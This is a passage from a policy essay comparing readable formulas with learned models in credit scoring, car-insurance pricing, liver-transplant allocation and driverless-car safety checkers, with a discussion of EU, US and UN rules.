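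Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the result. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The main duties for these systems, including logging, don't start until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a firm automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This wouldn't change the right to an explanation that the court applied to Dun & Bradstreet, because that right comes from Article 15.

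### Do readable rules make decisions fairer?

The two traditional arguments for deciding by explicit rules are notice and equal treatment. People who know a rule in advance can plan around it, so Ruth could pay off her cards before applying. Two clerks using the same table will also give her the same answer, while two loan officers using their judgement may not.

Equal treatment is mostly an argument for consistency, which doesn't require a readable formula. The CFPB notes in its commentary that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and that unequal treatment is more likely when staff add their own discretion. A complex model also gives the same answer to two people with identical data, as long as the lender doesn't retrain it between the applications.

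Notice is a better argument for readable rules, but the law often provides less notice than this argument calls for. A driver in California can look up how an insurer sets its rates, while a US loan applicant may not learn which factors counted against her until after she is refused.

A readable rule can also be arbitrary. "No loans to anyone in this postcode" is clear, gives notice and treats everyone in the postcode alike. For years, hospitals widely used kidney function equations that included a race term, even though anyone could read them. One common version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. Patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant only once their estimated function fell low enough, so the race term could delay a Black patient's place in the queue.

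The published formula did help people change the practice. Critics could point to the exact term, work out its effect on a particular patient and propose an equation without it. The transplant network barred the race-based calculations in 2022 and later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of affected patients. A readable rule can still be unfair, but the unfairness can be much easier to prove. If a complex model had learned the same adjustment from other data, critics would have had to find it first.

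### Why lenders keep formulas that the law doesn't require

Few of these laws require hand-built rules. California's ranking of car-insurance factors does, at least in part. The transplant network must publish its method, but it can derive the weights from data. Regulation B, the EU rulings and Article 86 require an explanation of a decision but let the firm choose the method.

A points table is often the easiest way for lenders to comply. The lender can find the reasons for a denial by subtracting points, and the factors usually have names that an applicant will recognise. The regulation also includes sample denial forms, and in CustomsMobile's copy of the text, a lender that uses the right form properly satisfies the duty to give reasons. A lender with a complex model has to build an explanation method, check its accuracy, translate its output and perhaps defend all of this in court. If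 the model is only slightly better at predicting defaults, the extra work may not be worth it.

We can't easily tell how many lenders keep points tables mainly for this reason, because habit and bank supervisors' guidance on managing models also encourage it. But the replacement test has different results for different formulas. A lender could replace its points table with a more accurate model, and the CFPB would have no ground to object under Regulation B as long as the lender could still give accurate reasons. If a Californian insurer let a better predictor outweigh drivers' safety records, however, the commissioner would have to reject the rates. Inexpensive and trustworthy explanation methods would therefore remove most of the legal case for the lender's table, while the insurer would need voters or legislators to change the law.

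## How much accuracy is lost by keeping readable formulas in credit, insurance and organ allocation?

A lender that keeps a points table can explain a refusal by showing where the applicant lost points, but it may also turn away people who would have repaid. The number of such refusals depends on how much better a complex model would predict. This gap also matters for the replacement test. If the table predicts just as well, the lender loses no accuracy by keeping it, so its choice isn't evidence that lenders would put accountability ahead of performance. Keeping a formula is evidence of that only when a complex model would predict better.

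In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that readable models often lose no accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or the number of missed payments. Rudin finds that when such data is properly prepared, neural networks and other complex models usually do little better than much simpler ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models also helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that three rules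 about age and past crimes predict equally well.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

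Rudin's argument is about the best readable model a skilled analyst could build. The formula an industry uses may be less accurate than that model, so a learned model that outperforms the formula doesn't by itself refute the argument.

### Credit scorecards against learned models

Lenders usually build a scorecard with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default $p$ from a weighted sum of facts about the applicant:

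$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ is a fact, such as the share of card limits in use, and each $\beta$ is its weight, estimated from past loans. The lender rescales the weights into points like Ruth's. Each fact adds its own amount regardless of the others. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) dates the method's dominance to the 1990s and partly attributes it to regulators' acceptance of such scorecards.

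The usual alternative to a readable formula is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Software such as XGBoost builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In such a model, the effect of high card balances can depend on the length of someone's credit history.

Researchers usually compare readable formulas with more complex models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

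*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) is one of the largest recent comparisons, and comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology. It used records of 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019 to predict who would default seriously within 12 months, for example by falling at least 90 days behind. For the traditional approach, it followed industry practice and used five scorecards for different kinds of borrower. Replacing the scorecards with XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.8653 to 0.8831 on the same credit-bureau data. Keeping the scorecards and adding bank-account data raised it by only 0.0029.

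The AUC gain was only 0.0178, but at a 3% risk cut-off, which Zhao and Cochran consider typical of mainstream lenders, approvals rose by 2.5 percentage points from 65.18%, and the share of defaulters who got approved fell by at least 9%. They estimate that a similar gain across the 55 million card accounts and 3.8 million mortgages that US lenders opened at such cut-offs in 2023 would add about two million cards and 152,000 mortgages.

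Those national figures are probably too high. Everyone in the sample had already obtained credit, so some of the extra approvals would only move borrowers between lenders. Many large banks and online lenders have also adopted machine learning already, so they can't make the same gain again. At the looser cut-offs that subprime lenders use, the learned models approved about as many people or fewer, though they were better at avoiding defaulters. The test loans came from the same period as the training data, so the results don't show how either kind of model would perform in a recession. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One supported the study.

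Other comparisons find a smaller loss. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested a logistic regression that treats a borrower's daily record as a curve instead of using the usual summary figures. Its AUC was 0.8996, against 0.8940 for XGBoost and 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression. The difference from XGBoost wasn't statistically significant. With only month-end data, the new model did no better than the standard one, so the improvement came mainly from the daily detail. Rudin would predict this result, since better data helped at least as much as a more complex model.

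The number of past loans matters too. In *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit datasets, logistic regression and boosted trees performed similarly with fewer than 300 loans with known outcomes, and logistic regression was ahead on average. With more loans, boosted trees did better. In a comparison using random samples of 200 to 1,000 loans, boosted trees did better on 10 of 15 datasets, and on one of them they scored 0.857 against 0.703. A lender with a new product and few past borrowers may lose no accuracy by using a scorecard, while a national card company would probably lose some.

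*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites an older benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, which found AUC gains of 3 to 5 points (0.03 to 0.05) for models that combine many predictors. Together these studies suggest a typical gap of zero to about 5 points, which is too wide a range to settle how much accuracy readable formulas lose in general.

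Part of the explanation may be how many variables the readable model uses. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared several models on about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. A logistic regression on all 518 available variables had an AUC of 0.8626, against 0.8672 for XGBoost. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) was 0.0955, against 0.0934 for XGBoost. A linear formula with five variables had an error of 0.1103. Cutting the variables from 518 to five therefore added about seven times as much error as replacing XGBoost with logistic regression.

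Limiting a formula to a sum of separate contributions loses little accuracy, but making the sum short enough for a person to take in loses quite a lot. A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal mostly needs the contributions to be separate. It could find the largest shortfalls in a sum of 518 terms almost as easily as in a sum of five, though many of the terms, such as flags for missing data, would make poor reasons on a notice. Such a lender may lose almost no accuracy by using a long logistic formula, so keeping one is not evidence that it sacrifices performance for accountability.

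Accuracy can also differ between groups of borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a widely used score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their learned model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better. Researchers disagree about the effect on access to credit. Zhao and Cochran cite Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine learning widened gaps between some groups, and Blattner and Nelson, who found that it changed little because it couldn't make up for missing information in people's files.

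### What regulators lose by insisting on simple models

Blattner and colleagues also used their data to examine two ways of regulating lenders' models. A regulator may have different goals from a lender, such as smaller differences in approvals between racial groups, and can't take in a model with hundreds of variables. It could allow only simple formulas and control them completely, or let lenders use any model and inspect a simple summary of it.

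Under the second option, the regulator picks five variables and fits a linear formula to the predictions of the lender's model, to show roughly how they change with each variable. The lender may use the model only if the formula's five weights match values the regulator has set. Everything else about the model is up to the lender.

Blattner and colleagues prove when this is better for the regulator than a ban on complex models. In simplified form, the condition is

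$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_L - f_R - x_1'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_R - x_2'\beta)^2\big]$$

Here $f_L$ is the model the lender would choose, $f_R$ is the one the regulator would choose, $x_1$ holds the variables in the summary, and $x_2$ holds those in the simple formula. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between the two models the summary would miss. The right side measures how much accuracy $f_R$ would lose if it had to be a simple formula. A ban makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to describe in a few variables than $f_R$ is.

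In the credit-card test, the lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. These are the results when the regulator cares about differences between minority applicants and others:

| What the lender may use | Prediction error | Lead of non-minority applicants in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, with no check | 0.0934 | 4.5 |
| Only a five-variable formula | 0.1103 | 1.8 |
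| Any model, with a check on the variables that best predict repayment | 0.1025 | 0.9 |
| Any model, with a check on the variables that best predict group membership | 0.1031 | about 0 |

Both kinds of check gave smaller errors and a smaller approval gap than the five-variable formula. Checking the variables most closely related to the regulator's concern removed nearly all of the gap, while checking those that best summarise repayment left some of it.

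A second test, which concerned a regulator worried about recessions, had similar results and gives a better idea of how a bad formula hurts a lender. In good economic conditions, the five-variable formula approved 63% of the people who later defaulted, while the unrestricted model approved 53%. The formula also approved slightly fewer of the people who repaid.

These results are a strong argument against banning complex models as a way to improve outcomes. But the five-variable formula is much cruder than the scorecards lenders use, so the gap in the table overstates what a lender gives up in practice. The regulator in the experiment also knows its ideal model, because the researchers calculated it from the same data. A real agency would have to build one or guess the right weights. None of the checks provides the reasons that Regulation B requires, so a lender that passed the check in the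 last row would still need a way to tell Ruth why it had turned her down.

### A credit score as a common unit

Sometimes a lender keeps an old score because other firms use it too. In the US mortgage market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy loans from lenders, guarantee them, and package them for investors. According to Fannie Mae's answers to lenders' questions, the two companies required Classic FICO credit scores for nearly 30 years. Their fees depend partly on the score, and investors use scores to judge how risky a package of loans is. Lenders and investors can therefore compare loans without agreeing on a model of default or exchanging borrowers' files.

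FICO doesn't publish its formula, so readability can't be the reason for using it. A neural network could do the same job if everyone used the same one and it didn't change without warning. The score is a shared standard, like the Model Context Protocol, and no lender can switch to a more accurate one alone while the buyer of its loans asks for FICO. Relying on it can reduce accuracy. In the data of Blattner and colleagues, a logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score had an AUC of 0.8429, about 0.024 below XGBoost. In Zhao and Cochran's data, however, a traditional score did as well as their own scorecards.

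Replacing Classic FICO in mortgage lending has been slow. A 2018 law required a process for approving newer scores, and in 2022 FHFA, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, validated VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, which can take rent payments into account. FHFA then chose an interim phase in which lenders may use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens Door To Credit Score Competition* (2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened the way to immediate use of VantageScore in April 2026. *Breaking Advocacy Update*, in the mortgage bankers' trade association's MBA Newslink, adds that approved lenders can adopt the new models as their systems become ready, and that the Federal Housing Administration planned to accept both newer scores within months.

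Using two credit scores creates a new problem even if each is accurate. Suppose fees drop at a score of 740, and a borrower has 735 on one model and 745 on the other. The lender will submit the 745. If the two scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher one will exceed the borrower's true level by about 11 points on average ($20/\sqrt{\pi}$). Real scores draw on much of the same data, so their errors overlap and the bias would be smaller, but it is always upward.

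The consultancy Milliman warns that if lenders can choose between credit scores, they could take on more risk within a given score range while paying lower fees. It has estimated the fee changes needed to offset this. Hollier (2025), in *Concerns Linger About Lender Choice on Credit Scores*, reports that some economists expect score inflation and lower revenue for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Hollier (2025), in *VantageScore Move Raises Questions for MBS Investors*, adds that investors may need time to work out how VantageScore affects prices and hedging.

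Separate fee tables for each score could fix much of this. Until then, adding a more accurate second score could leave the companies with less reliable information about the loans they buy. The old score may therefore be worth keeping because lenders and the companies both use it, even if a lender working alone would have replaced it.

### Car insurance as a table of multipliers

Insurers commonly set prices with a generalised linear model (GLM), a family of methods that includes logistic regression. They usually estimate two things separately, how many claims a driver will make in a year and how much each claim will cost, and multiply them. For each part, the model adds up weights on a logarithmic scale. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the insurer can write the whole model as a table of multipliers:

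$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = e^{\beta_0} \times \prod_j e^{\beta_j z_j}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected number of claims or the expected cost of one, and each $z$ is 1 if the driver belongs to a category and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the driver is 22, has a powerful car, and has made no previous claims:

| Item | Claims per year | Cost per claim | Combined |
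|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.12 | €1,500 | €180 |
| Aged 18 to 25 | × 1.6 | × 1.1 | × 1.76 |
| Powerful car | × 1.2 | × 1.1 | × 1.32 |
| No previous claims | × 0.8 | × 1.0 | × 0.80 |
| Result | 0.184 | €1,815 | about €335 |

A regulator can read each multiplier in a filed rate and ask for the evidence behind it. But a simple table raises the price for a powerful car by the same percentage for a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old, unless an actuary adds a separate multiplier for that combination of age and car.

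Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, compared a carefully built generalized linear model (GLM) with several kinds of tree model on claims from a Belgian insurer. They split the data into six parts and priced each part with models fitted without it. Boosted trees predicted the number of claims best in all six parts, but no model was clearly best at predicting the cost of claims. A random forest, which averages many separate trees, predicted the number of claims less well than the GLM.

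To estimate the difference in money, the researchers assumed that the insurer charged the GLM's prices and could compare them with the boosted model's. If the boosted price was much lower, the policy was probably overpriced and profitable, and if it was much higher, the insurer was probably losing money. Keeping only the policies whose ratio of boosted price to GLM price fell below a cutoff gave an average profit of around 3.3% across all possible cutoffs. On a median premium of about €155, that is roughly €5 a year.

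That figure is a rough guide, because a real insurer can't drop customers so freely. Some of the gain might also be unavailable to European insurers, because the boosted model used the driver's sex, which they are no longer allowed to use in pricing. The reverse test, which used the GLM to look for mistakes in the boosted prices, also found some, but fewer. The GLM was more accurate in the middle three of five groups of policies, where the two prices were closer, and the boosted model was more accurate in the two extreme groups. For half of the drivers, the two prices were within 12% of each other.

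The largest pricing errors still matter a great deal in a competitive market. A rival with more accurate prices could offer the overcharged drivers a better deal, leaving the first insurer with the ones it undercharges. A gap worth €5 a policy within one firm could cost much more if the overcharged drivers left.

An insurer can narrow the gap by using a flexible model to design the table. To build their GLM, Henckaerts and colleagues first fitted a model with smooth curves for variables such as the driver's age and a smooth map of regional risk. They then used decision trees to cut each curve into bands and a clustering method to group the postcodes. Finally, they fitted an ordinary GLM to the bands and groups. The resulting table predicted claims about as well as the flexible model.

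An insurer could do something similar with boosted trees, which can reveal combinations that an actuary missed. In the Belgian data, engine power raised the risk more steeply for petrol cars than for diesel ones. The insurer could add that combination to its table and file the table with the regulator. It is unclear how many filed tariffs were built this way. Rudin's objection to explanations would apply if the insurer charged the boosted model's prices and filed the table only to explain them, but here the table itself would set every price.

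Insurance is slightly better evidence than credit that people keep a readable formula even when it is less accurate. At the time of the Belgian study, GLMs were the industry standard, and Henckaerts and colleagues note that pricing models have to meet legal requirements for transparency. The accuracy gap was real for the number of claims but small in money, and a good table can close part of it. An insurer might also reasonably decide that €5 a policy wouldn't cover the cost of a new pricing system, in which case it would be keeping the GLM for performance reasons rather than for transparency.

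### MELD and OPOM for liver patients

In liver allocation, a gap in accuracy can cost lives. The original MELD formula uses three blood measurements:

$$\text{MELD} = 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 6.43$$

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine indicates how well the kidneys work. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores about 22. Patients with higher scores are placed higher in the queue. Later versions added more terms, including one for the patient's sex.

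In 2018, Bertsimas and colleagues developed a learned alternative called Optimized Prediction of Mortality (OPOM). According to *Smart match*, a review of AI in organ allocation, they trained it on 1,618,966 observations to predict whether a patient would die or become unsuitable for a transplant within three months. The records came from a national database of every patient on the waiting list, according to *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*.

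Bertsimas and colleagues then ran both systems through a simulator that the US transplant registry provides for testing allocation rules. In the simulation, *Smart match* reduced deaths by about 418 with 6,139 transplants, or about 7 fewer deaths for every 100 transplants. A better ranking doesn't create more livers, so the benefit has to come from giving them to patients who would otherwise have died soonest.

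If the result is right, the loss from keeping a readable formula is far larger in organ allocation than in credit or insurance. But the result comes from a simulation by the team that built OPOM. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation systems, points out that no other researchers had validated the model. The simulation also compared OPOM with the version of MELD used at the time. MELD 3.0 was developed three years after OPOM and may have closed part of the gap, so the 418 deaths aren't an estimate of the effect of choosing MELD 3.0 over OPOM.

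The reviews even differ on which variables OPOM uses. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* says it uses those in MELD, while *Smart match* lists others, including race and the cause of liver failure. Whether OPOM uses race would matter a great deal to the transplant network, which barred race-based kidney calculations in 2022.

Other learned models do little to settle the size of the gap. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reviewed 17 studies that used machine learning to prioritise liver patients. Neural networks in some of them beat MELD's AUC by 0.05 to 0.16, much more than the 0.0178 that Zhao and Cochran found for credit. But these studies had small samples or no test on outside patients, so the models may have fitted quirks of their own data. In one Iranian study, only 9 of 193 patients died.

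Another Iranian study suggests that MELD's main weakness may be its inputs. Adding grip strength and muscle mass to routine blood results raised the AUC for deaths within three months from 0.61 to 0.75. The resulting "Sina score" came from LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful variables, so the score could still be a simple formula. The study had only 64 patients, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Rudin's argument and the credit study that used daily data. Grip strength would be an awkward input for a national waiting list, however, because patients could move up by squeezing less hard, while blood tests are much harder to fake.

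*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives three reasons why the US approved MELD 3.0 instead of OPOM: people could verify it, it generalised well, and its formula was easy to understand. The first two are at least partly about performance, since a transplant network that isn't sure a model will work on new patients has a good reason to reject it even if nobody asks for an explanation. Only the third is clearly about accountability. *Smart match* describes OPOM as a classification tree, a series of questions that leads to a probability, so a doctor could in principle follow it for one patient. The objection is that the whole tree is too complex for people to understand.

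Of these formulas, MELD is therefore the most likely to have been kept despite a large loss of accuracy, but this isn't proven. If independent researchers tested OPOM and MELD 3.0 on the same recent patients and OPOM still saved hundreds more lives, doubts about OPOM's reliability would no longer justify rejecting it. The transplant network would then have to defend the readable formula on accountability alone.

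## Why do driverless cars and aircraft keep engineered safety checks?

The transplant network had to choose between MELD and OPOM, because a waiting list can have only one ranking. Car makers can combine learned and hand-built parts. In a common design, a learned component proposes a trajectory, the path and speeds the car would follow over the next few seconds. Separate software, called the checker, then accepts the proposal or replaces it with a safer manoeuvre such as braking. A permission system treats an agent's tool calls in much the same way, but a checker's limits come mostly from physics and traffic law rather than from what somebody has authorised.

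### One braking decision

In this invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a stationary lorry comes into view 40 metres ahead. The learned driver proposes to hold its speed for another second, perhaps because lorries in its training data often moved off. The checker calculates the distance the car needs to stop:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes take effect and $a$ is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. After another second at the same speed, the lorry would be 25 metres away, so the car could no longer stop in time. The checker rejects the proposal and brakes immediately, and the car stops 13.75 metres short of the lorry.

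An engineer can follow every step of this calculation, but the answer depends on the assumptions. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to about 35.6 metres, so the checker has to intervene much earlier.

Moving traffic requires more guesswork, because the gap a car needs when following another at the same speed depends on how hard the one in front might brake. A checker that assumes 8 m/s² requires a gap of 12.2 metres, while one that assumes 6 m/s² requires 7.5 metres. If another vehicle merges 10 metres ahead, the cautious checker brakes and the other does nothing. The cautious checker will therefore sometimes brake unnecessarily, which annoys passengers and may cause a rear-end collision.

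The checker also needs the lorry's position, which it usually gets from learned components. If they overestimate the distance by 10 metres throughout, the checker will let the car continue until the lorry is actually 16.25 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 39 km/h, even though the formula was right and the software applied it correctly.

### Why a separate checker makes safety easier to prove

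Suppose the learned driver proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in a million miles, and the checker misses one in 100 of these. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through once in 100 million miles.

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car fails less than once in 100 million miles, a firm would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a failure. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has driven a little over 200 million miles in total without a human driver. But if the firm can test the parts separately, it needs only about 3 million failure-free miles for the learned driver and about 300 test scenarios without a miss for the safety checker. The firm may also be able to retrain the driver without retesting the checker, as long as the new version makes similar kinds of mistake.

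The saving depends heavily on the two parts failing independently. If one in ten dangerous proposals has a cause that defeats both parts, such as low sun shining into cameras they share, the checker misses all of those proposals. The car then fails about once in 9 million miles, roughly eleven times as often as the simple calculation suggested. Giving the checker separate sensors can therefore matter as much as giving it a good formula.

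A checker can both prevent crashes and give the firm an argument that an outsider can examine. A firm may keep one for either reason or both, which makes checkers unusually hard to classify under the replacement test.

### What Nvidia, Waymo and Tesla built

| Design | What drives the car | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz | An end-to-end network | A conventional driving system running in parallel |
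| Waymo | A large learned model that also produces a readable list of objects and roads | A separate validation layer, itself partly learned |
| Tesla, from version 12 | An end-to-end network | Tesla removed most of the hand-written city-driving code |

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving decisions without hand-designed steps in between. According to NVIDIA, such a network does the core driving in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA while a "classical" safety system runs beside it. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver has to supervise it all the time.

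Something has to choose between the learned driving system and the classical one. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. The accounts of how it works are second-hand and don't quite match. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of Huang's keynote at the CES 2026 trade show, says it gives control to the learned system when confidence is high and to the classical one when it is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. The difference matters because a network can be confident and wrong, and comparing the two paths could catch that mistake while a confidence threshold alone would not.

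Nvidia gives both safety and regulation as reasons for the design. Its *Mercedes Benz* page says the design "helps prevent crashes and builds regulatory trust". In a 2026 post about robotaxis, Nvidia accepts that AI models can match human driving but adds that "regulators require more than performance". It therefore proposes a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions, which always give the same output for the same input. Nvidia sells this layer, so it has an interest in regulators wanting one.

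Waymo's cars have no human driver, so nobody in the car can correct a bad decision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, as Sutton would recommend, so that data would decide what matters instead of "brittle human priors". But Waymo also calls its independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for driving without a human. The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

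Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The limits are fixed, but learned methods help judge whether a trajectory stays within them, so the checker is only partly hand-built. Waymo's case for it depends more on its being separate from the driver than on people being able to read it. Anthropic's auto mode similarly combines written criteria with a learned classifier.

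The safety check may not be fully separate from the driving model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the main model passes information between its parts as learned numbers but also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. A check needs this explicit form because a stopping-distance formula can use "lorry, 40 metres" but not a few thousand unlabelled numbers. However, the same model also produces signals for validating trajectories. If the model fails to detect the lorry, the checker could miss it too, unless the checker processes the sensor data independently.

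Tesla, by contrast, moved city driving to a single network in version 12 of its driving software, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code", according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In a demonstration described by InsideEVs, Musk said the old version had code for recognising a roundabout and the new one did not. These statements concern the code that drove the car, so they don't rule out hand-written limits elsewhere, such as in emergency braking.

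During the same demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign without stopping and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. A network trained on human driving will learn not to stop fully, while a checker containing the traffic law would have rejected the manoeuvre. Whether failing to stop counts as worse performance depends on whether the task is to drive like a person or to obey the law. The same problem made security hard to classify for AI agents.

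### Do the checkers prevent crashes?

Waymo gives a performance reason. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would also favour a company with Waymo's head start, and names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as firms going further towards end-to-end driving. There is also an accountability reason, since Waymo's heading for this lesson is about building trust. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) interpreted the company's earlier description of its architecture as an attempt to win trust after fatal incidents involving pets.

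The available safety figures don't settle which reason is doing the work:

- Waymo reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it covers the whole system, including lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), radar, detailed maps and the choice of where to operate.
- Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Its tests cover crash protection and emergency braking, so the result says little about whether the end-to-end network needs the classical system beside it.
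- Volunteers who track Tesla's software recorded 40 miles of city driving per critical intervention by the driver, up from 21, according to Fortune. Tesla had moved city driving to the network well before then, so the change probably compares two versions of the network, and it can't show the effect of removing the code.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't help much, because the firms also differ in sensors, maps, territory and human supervision.

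A fair test would compare the same learned driver with and without its checker, but serious crashes are too rare for this to work on real roads. If a car without a checker had one serious crash every 50 million miles and the checker halved that rate, a trial would need more than 2 billion miles in each group to detect the difference reliably. That is over ten times the total Waymo has driven. The firm would also have to put passengers in cars it expected to be more dangerous.

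Simulation is more practical. Engineers could replay the same situations with the checker on and off, then count the crashes it prevents and the crashes it causes by braking unnecessarily. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could probably run this test, although the simulator would have to reproduce the rare sensing errors that cause trouble. Engineers could also run the checker on the road without letting it control the car, log when it would have stepped in, and examine what happened next. The frequency of interventions is a poor measure of the checker's value, since a checker that intervenes once in 100,000 miles may still prevent most of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

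Evidence that firms keep the checker for accountability would have to come from cases where it makes no measurable difference. If a firm's simulations found no benefit and it kept the checker because an approval authority expected one, accountability would be the reason. EU authorities must approve a car before sale, while manufacturers in the US certify their own. If a maker dropped its checker only in the US, that would show it had kept the checker for the European authority. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz began their rollout in the US with the classical system included, which is evidence that approval isn't the only reason, but only slight evidence, because one design for every market is cheaper and American firms still have to answer to courts.

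### What the UN driving rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. The forum held two votes on identical sets of rules because two international agreements have different members, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The US, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how to put the rules into national law.

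The version under the older 1958 agreement would have more immediate effect, because countries in that agreement accept each other's approvals, but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified members of this version, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object within six months. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

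The rules centre on the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In the lorry example, the claim might be that the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. The argument would name the causes of failure, such as wet roads and sensing errors, and the evidence would include tests of each. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, test through simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and report problems after the car goes on sale. According to Gardner (2026), the car must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

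None of this requires hand-written driving logic. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found that it mandated no specific technology and set no numerical performance requirements. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. In the terms used for credit and insurance law, this approach is closest to a standard for results, with an added duty to justify the evidence. A checker makes that justification easier to write, much as a points table makes it easier for a lender to find reasons for a decision.

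A firm with an end-to-end network and no checker could therefore apply for approval. It would have to base its case mostly on statistics from driving and simulation, and the authority could demand more testing. Nobody will know how strictly authorities will treat such cases until they start deciding them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets more detailed rules for cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h, requires them to avoid collisions and lists test scenarios, such as an obstacle just beyond the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria. These requirements describe what the car must do, so a learned driving system can meet them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China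 is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves under set conditions.

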